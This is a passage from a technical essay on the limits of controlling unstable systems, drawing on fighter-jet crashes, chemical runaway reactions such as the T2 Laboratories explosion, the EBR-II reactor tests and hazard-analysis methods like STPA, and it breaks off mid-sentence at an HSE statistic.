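A peak of s corresponds to a phase margin of 2 arcsin(1/(2s)), which is 33 degrees for s = 1.75. When Stein rounded the corners of the ideal curve so that a real controller could follow it, he got 35 degrees, but the military specification required 45. By the same formulas, 45 degrees would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 radians per second. Faster computers alone would not have been enough, because the fuselage would still have bent at 40 radians per second and the actuators would have been inadequate at 70.

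Several design teams had looked for an acceptable controller with automated methods that hid the limit. They agreed that the limit was real only late in the project, after heated arguments. The X-29 flew under a special exemption from the specification. The margins that engineers measured in flight closely matched the curve Stein had derived from the integral. The aircraft completed 374 test flights without an accident before it retired in 1992, so a loop with a thin margin can evidently work for years when the people operating it know how thin the margin is.

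Stein's resulting rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. At exactly ten times, the formula for the stick gives a peak of exp(π/10), or 1.37, and a phase margin of about 43 degrees, before the designer asks for any improvement at low frequencies. The rule describes a comfortable margin, not the limit of what is possible. It would allow a person to balance only sticks longer than about six metres.

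The growth rate also determines whether a person can take over if the controller stops. On the X-29, a pitch error of 1 degree would have reached 16 degrees in under half a second, too fast for a pilot to take over. Stein said of such aircraft that "if the controller fails, you eject or you die". He estimated that even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is why the X-29 carried three digital control channels and three analogue ones as backup.

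### The recoverable region

Bode's integral assumes that the actuators can always deliver what the controller demands. To see what happens when they can't, take the simplest unstable plant with a control input u:

dx/dt = px + u, with |u| at most U

Suppose that x is positive. The strongest correction is u = −U, and it reduces x only if px is less than U. If x is greater than U/p, x keeps growing even under full correction. The same holds on the negative side. The recoverable region, meaning the states from which the controller can still bring the system back, is therefore

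|x| < U/p

No choice of controller enlarges it. The root and frequency tests do not detect this boundary.

If p = 6 per second and the actuator can change x by at most 60 degrees per second, the boundary is at 10 degrees. If a steady disturbance such as wind pushes in the direction of the deviation at 20 degrees per second, only 40 degrees per second remain for the correction, and the boundary moves in to 6.7 degrees. A designer therefore has to calculate the boundary for the worst disturbance the machine may encounter, and limit the commands an operator can give.

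If the controller does nothing, a deviation that starts at x₀ follows x₀ exp(pt) and reaches the boundary after

t = (1/p) ln(U/(p|x₀|))

In the example, a deviation of 1 degree reaches the boundary in 0.38 seconds. Doubling the actuator's strength moves the boundary to 20 degrees but adds only 0.12 seconds, which is one doubling time. Halving the growth rate also moves the boundary to 20 degrees, but it extends the time to 1 second. A slower plant is therefore usually a better choice than a stronger actuator when the designer can choose between them.

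### Delay

A controller also loses time measuring, calculating and moving its actuators. Suppose that it pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with gain k, but acts on a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = p x(t) − k x(t − τ)

The gain has to be larger than p, or the correction could not stop even a slow drift. If it is too large, the loop hunts. Substituting s = iω, as for the steam engine, gives the upper limit:

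k cos ωτ = p and k sin ωτ = ω

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan ωτ = ω/p, which is the same as

tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(pτ)

Between 0 and 90 degrees the tangent of an angle is always larger than the angle itself in radians, so the left side is greater than 1. A range of working gains therefore exists only if

pτ < 1

When the growth rate p multiplied by the delay τ is 1 or more, no gain stabilises the loop. For a growth rate of 6 per second, the delay must be shorter than 0.167 seconds. The range of workable gains narrows well before the delay reaches that limit. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, any gain between 6 and 12.1 works. With 0.15 seconds, the gain has to be between 6 and 7.0, so an error of 17% in the actuator's strength could cause a loss of control.

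A more elaborate controller can do better by using a model to predict what x will be when its correction arrives. In theory, a perfect prediction removes the limit on pτ, but the limit on force remains. A sudden disturbance grows by a factor of exp(pτ) before any correction reaches it, so the controller can recover only from disturbances smaller than (U/p) exp(−pτ). With p = 6 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the largest recoverable disturbance in the earlier example falls from 10 degrees to 3.

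### Actuators that cannot move fast enough

An actuator may be strong enough and still take too long to build up its force. Suppose that u can change no faster than R per second. The combination z = x + u/p then obeys

dz/dt = pz + (1/p) du/dt

This has the same form as the original equation, with R/p in place of U, so the controller can recover only if

|x + u/p| < R/p²

The largest recoverable deviation is now inversely proportional to the square of the growth rate, so doubling the growth rate cuts it to a quarter. It also depends on what the actuator is doing at that moment. In an example where p is again 6 and the correction can change by 120 degrees per second in each second, the controller can recover from 3.3 degrees if the actuator starts from rest. If the actuator is still pushing the wrong way at 12 degrees per second because it has not finished an earlier command, the limit drops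 to 1.3 degrees.

A control surface that swings by an angle A at a frequency ω must reach a speed of Aω. If its top speed is 60 degrees per second, it can follow swings of 5 degrees at up to 12 radians per second, but swings of 20 degrees at only up to 3 radians per second. Above these frequencies it moves back and forth at constant speed, in a triangular wave that lags further behind larger commands. Rate limits therefore reduce the available bandwidth when deviations are large. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 controller with such limits, the aircraft followed small commands normally, apart from a large overshoot. With slightly larger commands the surfaces began to move in triangular waves, and with commands a little larger still the aircraft diverged.

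### Pilots inside the loop

In an unstable fighter, the automatic stabilisation and the pilot use the same control surfaces. If the pilot's commands move the surfaces at full speed, little or no speed is left for stabilisation, and the aircraft responds late. The pilot's corrections then also arrive late and can add to the motion, as the governor's do in a hunting engine. Engineers call the result a pilot-induced oscillation. AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), a NATO review, treats such oscillations as failures of the design process, although the name suggests that the pilot is at fault.

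The first prototype of the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen crashed in February 1989 while landing on its sixth flight. According to the Aeroseum museum's *The Gripen*, the aircraft began to swing violently from side to side. The Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet’s Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project* reported that the chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error. Stein attributes the crash to unstable oscillations in which the actuators saturated. The Gripen's instability grew only about half as fast as the X-29's, and its control hardware had not failed.

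The YF-22, a prototype of the American F-22 fighter, crashed in 1992 during a planned low pass over a runway. *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (Dornheim, 1992), an Aviation Week article, describes the Air Force's investigation. The pilot raised the landing gear while briefly holding the stick fully forward. Raising the gear switched the flight computer to settings under which a full forward push commanded a pitching motion four times as fast as with the gear down. Software meant to smooth the switch added a temporary nose-up command. When the pilot released the stick, the nose rose unexpectedly. He pushed forward again, now with the more sensitive settings, and the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed of 60 degrees per second.

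The investigators added up the delays in the pilot's loop early in the oscillation. The stick lagged the aircraft's motion by 0.15 seconds, the tail surfaces lagged the stick by 0.05, and the aircraft lagged the surfaces by 0.35. The total of 0.55 seconds was half the oscillation's period of 1.1 seconds, so each correction added to the next swing. The rate limit added another 0.3 seconds of delay. The aircraft had been 40 feet above the ground, and it hit the runway 7.5 seconds after the oscillation began. The pilot thought something had broken, and was later surprised by how much forward stick he had used. In a simulator, the oscillation died away quickly if the pilot let go of the stick.

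### The second Gripen crash

Saab, the Gripen's manufacturer, redesigned the control laws, which are the rules the computer uses to turn stick movements and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. In September 1993, a group of American experts found that the aircraft now took off and landed very well. But another Gripen had already crashed on 8 August, during a slow turn at an air display over Stockholm. The pilot, who had also survived the 1989 crash, ejected unharmed. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, and one woman spent three weeks in hospital with burns.

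SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident investigation board's report, reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's crash recorder and a cockpit video recording. It finds that the aircraft's angle to the airflow averaged 21.7 degrees, slightly above the display programme's limit of 20. Above 20 degrees the automatic roll trim switched off, and the pilot had to hold the stick 2 degrees to the right to keep the bank steady. When he rolled level, he moved the stick about as far as in practice, but because it started 2 degrees to the right, it briefly reached its stop. The aircraft rolled about 25% more sharply than in practice and went past level.

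The pilot corrected to the left and forward, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum speed. The delay between stick and aircraft grew, and an oscillation built up in both roll and pitch. He then pulled back hard. Because of the delay, the automatic stabilisation was pushing the nose up at the same moment, and the nose rose violently. The correction needed to stabilise the aircraft grew faster than the surfaces could move, until it was larger than they could mechanically produce. About 2.5 seconds after the roll began, full forward stick no longer had any effect.

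The aircraft had a warning light and tone for this condition, but they came on about two seconds after a control surface first reached its maximum speed, too late for the pilot to do anything. Engineers had delayed every warning in the aircraft by about a second to avoid false alarms, without checking how the delay would affect each one. Earlier that year, evaluation pilots had found this warning a nuisance because they noticed nothing wrong with the handling when it came on. They recommended changing its threshold or removing it.

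Saab had also seen the problem in advance. An engineer testing the software in a simulator made the aircraft go out of control with a few full stick movements. A test pilot repeated this, though less easily, and judged the margin sufficient. Someone closed the report by ticking "No action". A review group noted that other simulator tests had ended the same way, but considered such stick movements a poor measure of how the aircraft would behave during a precise flying task. SHK also reproduces measurements that should have prompted more caution about the simulator. Three pilots' stick activity, measured on the same scale, was 14, 24 and 11 in real landings but 10, 7 and 2 in simulated ones. Pilots who move the stick so much less in the simulator are unlikely to find a limit that depends on moving it fast.

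### How far rate limits explain the accidents

All the catastrophic cases that AGARD reviewed involved actuators at their rate limits. The limits did not necessarily start the oscillations, because any oscillation that grows large enough will drive the surfaces to their maximum speed. Mitchell, Kish and Seo point out in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* that many of the aircraft seem to have been prone to oscillation beforehand. The YF-22 fits their view, because investigators who analysed four earlier passes that had ended safely found similar delays and predicted moderate oscillation. In the second Gripen crash, by contrast, the surfaces reached their rate limit first and the long delays followed. In both accidents the limit turned a difficult moment into a loss of control, so a designer has reason to avoid it whether or not it came first.

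After the second crash, a review group from Saab and the Swedish defence procurement agency concluded that the pilot could give larger and faster commands than the system could carry out. The group proposed softening the aircraft's response in software, removing the delay on the warning, restricting flight until new tests were complete, and tightening the rules for closing reports. It also considered linking the stick to the control surfaces so that the pilot could feel them lag, as in older aircraft, but rejected this as too complex. The next redesign succeeded, and by 1996 Saab had delivered 30 Gripens. Stein had warned, though, that designing for a lower available bandwidth makes the loop less sensitive to rate limits but also worsens control, a tradeoff that Bode's integral makes unavoidable.

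French engineers had accepted that trade-off in advance for the Rafale, an unstable fighter of the same generation. They recorded pilots' stick movements in the simulator, replayed them on a computer across the full range of flight conditions, and looked for every case in which the aircraft came near a physical limit. They then limited the pilot's commands in software to prevent those cases. The stabilisation system always kept enough control authority, even if that meant ignoring the pilot. The pilot's command is one more disturbance that the recoverable region must account for, and the Rafale's designers fixed its maximum size.

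No software can do that for an outside disturbance. In September 2004 an F/A-22, the production version of the YF-22, crossed the wake of another fighter at 8,500 feet and began a growing oscillation in pitch. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* reports that the tail surfaces moved up and down at their maximum speed but did not stop the oscillation, although the pilot's commands were appropriate to the motion he felt. The aircraft landed safely. The U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005) reports that investigators found the control system had let the aircraft exceed its set limits.

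## Choosing a process that limits itself

Slowing down an unstable plant usually helps its controller more than strengthening the actuators does. A designer who can still choose the plant can sometimes do better by picking one whose own physics opposes deviations. *Thermal Process Safety* (ESCIS, 1993), a booklet from a safety commission of the Swiss chemical industry, describes the aim as processes that go to a safe condition by themselves even if the controls fail. The X-29's designers deliberately gave up this kind of stability for performance. Chemists and reactor designers can calculate the limits within which a process keeps it.

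### Heat production against heat loss

Many industrial reactions give off heat, and nearly all reactions speed up as they get hotter, which creates a positive feedback loop. A hotter mixture also loses heat faster to the vessel's wall, and this negative feedback opposes the first loop. The Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff described both effects in words in 1884. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov, who did not know van 't Hoff's account, put them into equations in 1927 and 1928, using mathematics from his work on electrical insulators that heat up and fail under high voltage.

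In simplified notation, the heat that the mixture produces and the heat that it loses each second are

q₁ = A exp(−E/RT) and q₂ = h(T − T₀)

T is the temperature of the mixture and T₀ that of the wall, both in kelvins (K), which are degrees Celsius counted from absolute zero. E is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the reaction responds to temperature, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. A depends on the amount and concentration of the chemicals, and h is the heat that the wall removes for each degree of difference between T and T₀. At 350 K and an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol), warming the mixture by 10 K multiplies q₁ by 2.6. According to ESCIS, the factor is usually two to three.

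Plotted against temperature, q₁ curves upward and q₂ is a straight line. If A is small, they cross twice. The lower crossing is a stable equilibrium, since a slightly hotter mixture loses more heat than it produces. The upper crossing is unstable, since any further warming makes the mixture produce more heat than it loses, which starts a runaway. If the wall is at 350 K, E is 100 kJ/mol, and A is half its critical value, the mixture settles 2.4 K above the wall temperature and runs away only if a disturbance heats it to about 31 K above the wall temperature.

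As A increases, the two crossings move toward each other until the line only touches the curve. Beyond that point, the mixture produces more heat than it loses at every temperature, so it has no equilibrium and heats up until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts.

At the point of contact the two heats are equal, and so are the slopes. The slope of the curve is q₁E/(RT²) and the slope of the line is h. Dividing one equation by the other leaves

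T − T₀ = RT²/E

Semenov (1942), in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, calculates that a reaction at 700 K with an activation energy of 60,000 calories per mole can heat up 16 K above its surroundings before it runs away. At 350 K and 100 kJ/mol, the limit is only about 10 K.

The same expression applies to any reactor with a constant wall temperature. At an equilibrium, the slope of the heat production is smaller than h only if T − T₀ is smaller than RT²/E. If the mixture has to run more than RT²/E above the coolant temperature, the equilibrium is unstable, and an operator or controller has to keep adjusting the cooling. A designer can therefore tell from two temperatures and an activation energy whether a process depends on its controller. The calculation ignores that the reaction uses up its ingredients, as Novozhilov (2018) notes of the basic theory. This consumption slows the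 reaction, so the limit is somewhat cautious, provided no other reaction begins.

Early experiments supported the theory. Semenov's colleague Zagulin measured the pressures at which the gas Cl₂O ignites at different temperatures. Under the theory, his results give an activation energy of about 22,700 calories per mole, close to the 21,000 to 22,000 that the British chemist Cyril Hinshelwood had found by measuring the reaction's speed directly.

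Semenov's equations also show that the ignition temperature depends on both the substance and its vessel. Doubling every dimension of a vessel multiplies the heat production by eight but the wall area only by four, so a reaction that needs no added cooling in a flask may run away in a tank. In an unstirred vessel, the heat must also travel further to reach the wall, and the safe rate of heat production per litre falls with the square of the vessel's size.

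### The T2 Laboratories explosion

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with a hydrocarbon in the solvent diglyme. One of the two owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, which sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. A vessel of that volume has about 1/21 as much wall area per litre as a one-litre vessel of the same shape.

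According to the US Chemical Safety Board's report on the accident, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), three of the first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly. T2 added cooling to the first step and changed the recipe from batch to batch without isolating the cause. In 2005 it increased the batch size by a third, and the investigators found no record of any new analysis.

The procedure relied heavily on control. Operators turned off the heating at 149 °C, let the reaction heat itself to 182 °C, and then started a program that injected water into a jacket around the reactor. The water boiled and the steam escaped into the open air, so the jacket would have stayed near 100 °C. By Semenov's criterion, a mixture 82 K hotter than its jacket is stable only if its activation energy is below about 21 kJ/mol. Semenov wrote that activation energies are usually above 20,000 calories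 per mole (84 kJ/mol), so constant cooling would almost certainly not have held the temperature steady.

On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the temperature kept rising after the operator should have started cooling. At 1:23 pm he had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died, including one of the owners, and 32 were injured. The CSB judged insufficient cooling to be the only credible cause but could not establish which part had failed. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe or mineral scale could each have made the cooling fail, and the operator had no backup water supply immediately available. Employees said T2 ran the cooling parts until they broke.

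The CSB then tested T2's recipe in sealed cells. The intended reaction began giving off heat at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C the sodium reacted with the solvent, and the temperature rose at 1,300 °C per minute until the cells burst. The owners probably did not know about this second reaction, although it began only 17 °C above the temperature at which operators started cooling. ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* cites a general rule to stay at least 100 °C below the temperature at which a known hazardous reaction begins. That would have limited T2 to about 100 °C, barely above the melting point of sodium, so it could hardly have followed the rule without changing the chemistry.

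A pressure relief device might still have saved the reactor if it had opened earlier. T2's reactor had a 4-inch rupture disk, a plate that breaks at a set pressure. Employees said it was set at 400 pounds per square inch and the owner had sized it for the hydrogen that the process normally gave off. The CSB concluded that once the solvent began to react, a device set at 400 was unlikely to have prevented the failure, whatever its size. The same disk set at 75 probably would have prevented it. At the lower pressure, the solvent and the hydrocarbon would have boiled during the intended reaction, and the escaping vapour would have carried away heat and reactants. Boiling limits temperature without any measurement or command, but only if the vessel opens at a pressure low enough for the liquid to boil in time.

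Companies still miss such hazards. In November 2024 a 2,500-gallon reactor exploded at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed workers. Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes 2nd Update for November* (2025) quotes the CSB's finding that the ingredients could undergo a runaway reaction even within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure. In tests, the mixture began to decompose at about 108 °C, and the sugar ingredient alone at about 146 °C. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* reports that the CSB's final report again found the pressure relief inadequate.

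### Limiting what can react

T2 loaded all the ingredients of the first step at the start, so the reactor always held enough energy to destroy it. ESCIS recommends adding one ingredient gradually where the chemistry allows it. If that ingredient reacts as soon as it enters, the feed rate determines how fast the reaction produces heat, and closing the feed valve stops the reaction.

In practice, some of the ingredient accumulates before it reacts. The possible rise in temperature after the feed stops is

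ΔT = (accumulated fraction) × (rise if everything reacted at once)

If the full reaction could heat the mixture by 200 K and no more than a tenth of the ingredient is ever in the vessel unreacted, the mixture can heat itself by at most 20 K more, even without cooling. The designer can then check whether this would start a decomposition. The protection depends on the reaction keeping pace with the feed. If the mixture is too cold, the unreacted ingredient accumulates, and the operator may see a low, steady temperature while the hazard grows.

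ESCIS also describes the economic drawback. Gradual feeding ideally requires a very fast reaction. A slower one often runs fast enough to be profitable only if a lot of the added ingredient is present at once, which brings back the stored energy that gradual feeding was meant to avoid.

### Delayed neutrons and the speed of a chain reaction

The number of neutrons in a nuclear reactor can drive its own growth because each fission, the splitting of a heavy atom such as uranium, releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. Physicists define the reactivity as ρ = (k − 1)/k, where each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. The power is steady at ρ = 0 and grows when ρ is positive. Reisch (2007), in *A Nuclear Reactor*, calls the neutron equations inherently unstable.

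Reactors are controllable because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. About 0.65% come from fission products that take around 12 seconds on average to release them. The others appear almost at once. With n for the neutron population, which is proportional to the power, and C for the fission products that have yet to release a neutron, the equations are

dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) n + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ) n − λC

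Here β is the delayed share, 0.0065, and Λ is the time from one generation to the next for neutrons that appear at once. A round value for a reactor that slows its neutrons with water or graphite is 0.0001 seconds. The fission products decay at an average rate λ of 0.08 per second. If both n and C grow as exp(pt), the equations reduce to

ρ = Λp + βp/(p + λ)

The period, which is 1/p, is the time in which the power grows by a factor of 2.7. Solving for p at several reactivities gives:

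| Reactivity ρ | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 69 s | 48 s |
| 0.0030 | 15 s | 10 s |
| 0.0060 | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 0.0065 | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 0.0075 | 0.1 s | 0.07 s |

When ρ exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons, and the period drops from 69 seconds to about 0.1 seconds. A control system with a one-second delay can easily manage the slower growth, but for the faster growth the simple controller of the previous section would need a delay shorter than 0.1 seconds. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, typically take a second or more to enter the core. In one second the power would multiply by more than 30,000 if nothing else changed, so only the reactor's own physics can act in time.

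### Temperature and void coefficients

The fastest natural feedback that slows the reaction comes from the fuel. When uranium gets hotter, its atoms vibrate more, and uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel, captures neutrons over a wider range of energies. Engineers call the change in reactivity per degree the fuel temperature coefficient. If the coefficient is −0.00003 per °C, for example, a 33 °C rise in fuel temperature cancels a reactivity of 0.001. The same rise would lower a reactivity of 0.0075 to 0.0065, which would end the fastest growth. Fission heats the fuel directly, so this feedback acts with almost no delay, but a burst that releases enough energy may still damage the fuel.

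The void coefficient describes how reactivity changes when coolant boils and forms bubbles. In most water-cooled reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, so boiling reduces reactivity. If graphite slows the neutrons instead, the water may mainly absorb them, and boiling can increase reactivity. More power then makes more steam, which raises the power again. Chernobyl's reactor had this positive void coefficient.

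A negative coefficient does not guarantee stability, because the response may come late. In the mid-1960s Reisch analysed a Swedish design for a boiling reactor cooled with heavy water, whose coefficients were still uncertain. With some values, a small disturbance produced a growing oscillation, and with others there was a runaway rise in power. Heat takes time to pass from fuel to coolant, and a delayed correction can make a reactor's power oscillate like the speed of a governed steam engine.

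### The EBR-II tests

On 3 April 1986, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory's Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho tested whether a reactor could survive on these natural responses alone. EBR-II produced up to 62.5 megawatts (MW) of heat, used metal fuel, and sat in a large pool of liquid sodium. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how the engineers cut the coolant flow and later the removal of heat from the pool. Both times, the reactor started at full power and the engineers did not scram it (rapidly insert the control rods).

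For the loss-of-flow test, the engineers bypassed the normal automatic scrams and switched off the main pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. A small auxiliary pump ran on a battery, as it would in a power cut. With less sodium flowing through it, the core heated up and expanded, so more neutrons escaped and the chain reaction died down. Temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell.

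Before the test, the engineers had calculated that the steel cladding around the hottest fuel might reach 802 °C, allowing for uncertainty. That was above the usual limit of 715 °C for events that operators expect from time to time. They had justified a higher temporary limit with furnace tests and by running one fuel assembly hot until its cladding failed. During the test, the measured coolant temperatures agreed well with the predictions, and the fuel was not damaged.

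For the loss of heat removal, they stopped the sodium loop that carried heat from the pool to the steam plant. The pool warmed up, and the structure that supported the core expanded. Planchon and colleagues give a simple estimate of how far the temperature had to rise, using a unit of reactivity equal to β. Taking the reactor from full power to zero released 0.30 units, which the warmer sodium had to cancel. Each degree Celsius at the core's inlet removed about 0.0072 units, so

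0.30/0.0072 ≈ 42 °C

The chain reaction had effectively stopped by the time the inlet had warmed by about 42 °C. The temperature at the top of the core fell throughout, so the fuel was never closer to its limit than in normal operation.

Metal fuel mattered because of those 0.30 units. When the power falls, the fuel cools and, through its temperature coefficient, adds reactivity. Metal conducts heat well, so it runs only a little hotter than the sodium and adds little reactivity as it cools. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside, so it adds more reactivity, and the coolant has to become hotter to compensate. Planchon and colleagues expected oxide cores, especially large ones, to respond much less favourably. They predicted the same good behaviour for large reactors with metal fuel, but only from calculations. *Operating and Test Experience with EBR-II, the IFR Prototype*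 (Sackett, 1997) also limits the result to reactors with metallic fuel.

The pumps also had to slow down gradually, because at high power the reactor would have needed a scram if the flow had stopped quickly. The engineers had modified the pump drives so that each motor-generator set stayed connected and the energy stored in its heavy rotating mass kept the pump turning for longer. This gave the core time to respond. In a test with an artificially extended run-down of 300 seconds, the predicted peak cladding temperature was only 672 °C.

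The tests also left out an important kind of accident, the mistaken withdrawal of a control rod. This could easily have added more reactivity than the core's expansion removed, so the engineers disconnected the motors that could withdraw the rods. For the loss-of-flow tests, they also installed a special scram that would act if the core became too hot. *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*, a summary from the same laboratory, describes work on surviving sudden power increases as still under way. EBR-II's results therefore show that a reactor can limit itself after losing its cooling, but they don't show that it cannot run away in other accidents.

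Within that range the evidence is unusually good, because the engineers worked up to the final tests in steps. They began the loss-of-flow tests in May 1985 at 16.7% power and compared measurements with predictions after each one. They also raised and lowered the coolant flow by 30% during normal operation to measure how strongly the core responded. Planchon and colleagues argue that these small, safe tests predicted the full-power results well enough that similar tests could be used on new designs.

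### What a self-limiting design costs

A process that limits itself usually performs less well in other ways. In 2023, engineers at Shidao Bay in China cut the cooling of two gas-cooled reactors, each producing 200 MW of heat, and both shut down and cooled without intervention. This was possible partly because each core produces only about 3 MW per cubic metre, compared with about 100 in a common pressurised-water reactor. But the lower power density also means that the plant has to be much larger for the same output. Battery designers make a similar trade-off when they choose lithium iron phosphate cells, which generally give off less heat in a thermal runaway than nickel-rich cells but store less energy per kilogram.

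A material that helps in one accident may set a tighter limit elsewhere. EBR-II's metal fuel and steel cladding form a mixture that melts at a lower temperature than either alone. *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* reports that the engineers ran the May 1985 tests at reduced power to stay well below that temperature.

Self-limitation also holds only over a limited range. A mixture that is stable at 2.4 K above its wall temperature still runs away if something heats it past the upper crossing, and a larger batch or a dirty cooling jacket can remove both crossings. A designer therefore has to state the largest disturbance the process can absorb by itself, and repeat the calculation whenever the recipe, fuel or size changes. Planchon and colleagues proposed relying on natural feedback to handle expected equipment failures, which would allow a much simpler scram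 system, but they kept that system as a backup.

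## Finding how the control will fail

The EBR-II engineers disconnected the motors that could withdraw the control rods because they knew which mistake the core could not tolerate. The designer of a new system lacks that knowledge and must list the dangerous faults before the system runs. Older methods for doing this start from parts that break, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, whether or not anything has broken.

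A small example is enough to compare them. A 50-kilowatt electric heater near the bottom of a tank keeps 500 litres of water at 60 °C. A program reads a thermometer and a level gauge, switches the heater on and off through a relay, and opens an inlet valve when the water is low. A separate thermal cut-out interrupts the heater's power at 90 °C. The thermometer and the cut-out are both halfway up the tank wall. Someone could be hurt if the water gets hot enough to scald badly, or if the heater runs without water around it and starts a fire.

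### Starting from broken parts

The US military published a procedure for failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949. Analysts list every part, the ways it could fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole system. The thermometer could read too high, read too low or stick at its last value. If it sticks at 55 °C, the program keeps the heater on, and only the cut-out prevents the water from becoming scalding hot.

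Many companies then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Scores of 8, 3 and 7 for the frozen thermometer would give 168. The scores are only rankings, so a failure with 168 is not necessarily twice as serious as one with 84.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from the accident and works back to its causes, joining them with "or" where any one is enough and with "and" where the accident needs all of them. The water overheats if the heater stays on and the cut-out fails. The heater stays on if the relay sticks, say once in 100 years, or the thermometer reads low, say once in 50 years. Together these happen about 0.03 times a year.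 If the cut-out fails on one demand in 100, the tree gives

0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 accidents a year

or about one in 3,300 years. The multiplication is valid only if no single cause can disable both the thermometer and the cut-out.

This tank has such a cause, and it involves no broken part. Suppose a worker shuts off the water supply and drains most of the tank for cleaning. The thermometer hangs in cool air and correctly shows 25 °C. The program switches the heater on, as instructed, and the cut-out is in the same cool air, so it does not trip. The level gauge shows that the tank is nearly empty, but the program has no instruction to stop heating when the level is low. An experienced analyst might notice this during an FMEA, but going through the parts one by one gives no particular reason to look for it.

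### Starting from unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA to find accidents of this kind. Its underlying theory treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing failures (*Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs*, Electronic Design). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

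The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. For the tank, the losses are injury and fire, and the hazards are water above 90 °C and a heater that is on while uncovered. The boundary should include the people who operate and clean the tank, because analysts who look only at the equipment will miss the worker with the drain valve.

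The second step is to draw the control structure, including each controller, the commands it can give and the information it receives. The program commands the heater and the inlet valve, while the worker commands the drain and the supply. The drawing clearly shows that the program receives no signal when the worker opens the drain.

In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types of unsafe action, which apply to the tank like this:

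| Type of unsafe action | Example in the heated tank |
|---|---|
| A controller does not give a command that safety requires | The program does not switch the heater off when the water passes 90 °C |
| A controller gives an unsafe command | The program switches the heater on while it is uncovered |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | After cleaning, the program starts the heater before it opens the inlet valve |
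| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The program closes the inlet valve before the water covers the heater |

Each entry has to state the circumstances, because "heater on" is safe in a full tank. Training slides from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) give the example of a chemical reactor, where a command to close the water valve is hazardous while the catalyst valve is open.

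In the fourth step, the analyst builds scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen. The program might make a wrong decision from correct readings, or it might receive wrong readings. A correct command might never reach the heater, or the heater might carry it out but the tank might not respond as the designer expected. New analysts often get stuck at this step, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to build the scenarios and check for gaps.

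The analysts would ask why the program might switch on the uncovered heater, and would find that the thermometer could be measuring cool air instead of water. They can then require that the heater run only while a separate switch, mounted just above it, detects water. The original specification lacked this rule, so the heater could have run uncovered even if every part of the tank met its specification.

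### How the methods compare

Leveson and Thomas claim that, in the comparisons they cite, STPA took less time than the older methods and found every scenario they found, plus many others, usually involving software or parts that had not failed. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results. One system is not enough to settle the question, and the outcome of any such comparison depends heavily on who does the analysis. Finding more hazards also doesn't prove that a method prevents more accidents.

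Critics object that STPA yields no probabilities. It can show that a drained tank is dangerous, but not whether the tank will drain once a year or once in a thousand years. A designer who has fifty scenarios and money to deal with ten needs a way to rank them, and some regulators require a number. One response is to borrow a ranking from the older methods. *STPA Guide*, which Berger wrote for the Finnish research centre VTT, includes optional extensions to the method and lists the risk priority number among its keywords.

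Supporters of STPA answer that failure rates exist only for parts with a record of failing. Engineers can measure how quickly relays wear out. A missing instruction in a program, however, causes the same wrong command every time certain circumstances arise, so its probability depends on how often they arise, which nobody can estimate before thinking of those circumstances. Both the objection and the answer are sound, so engineers can use STPA first to find the scenarios, then use a fault tree to estimate the probability of those that depend on hardware with known failure rates.

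There is some evidence on how often the specification is at fault. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the shares by primary cause:

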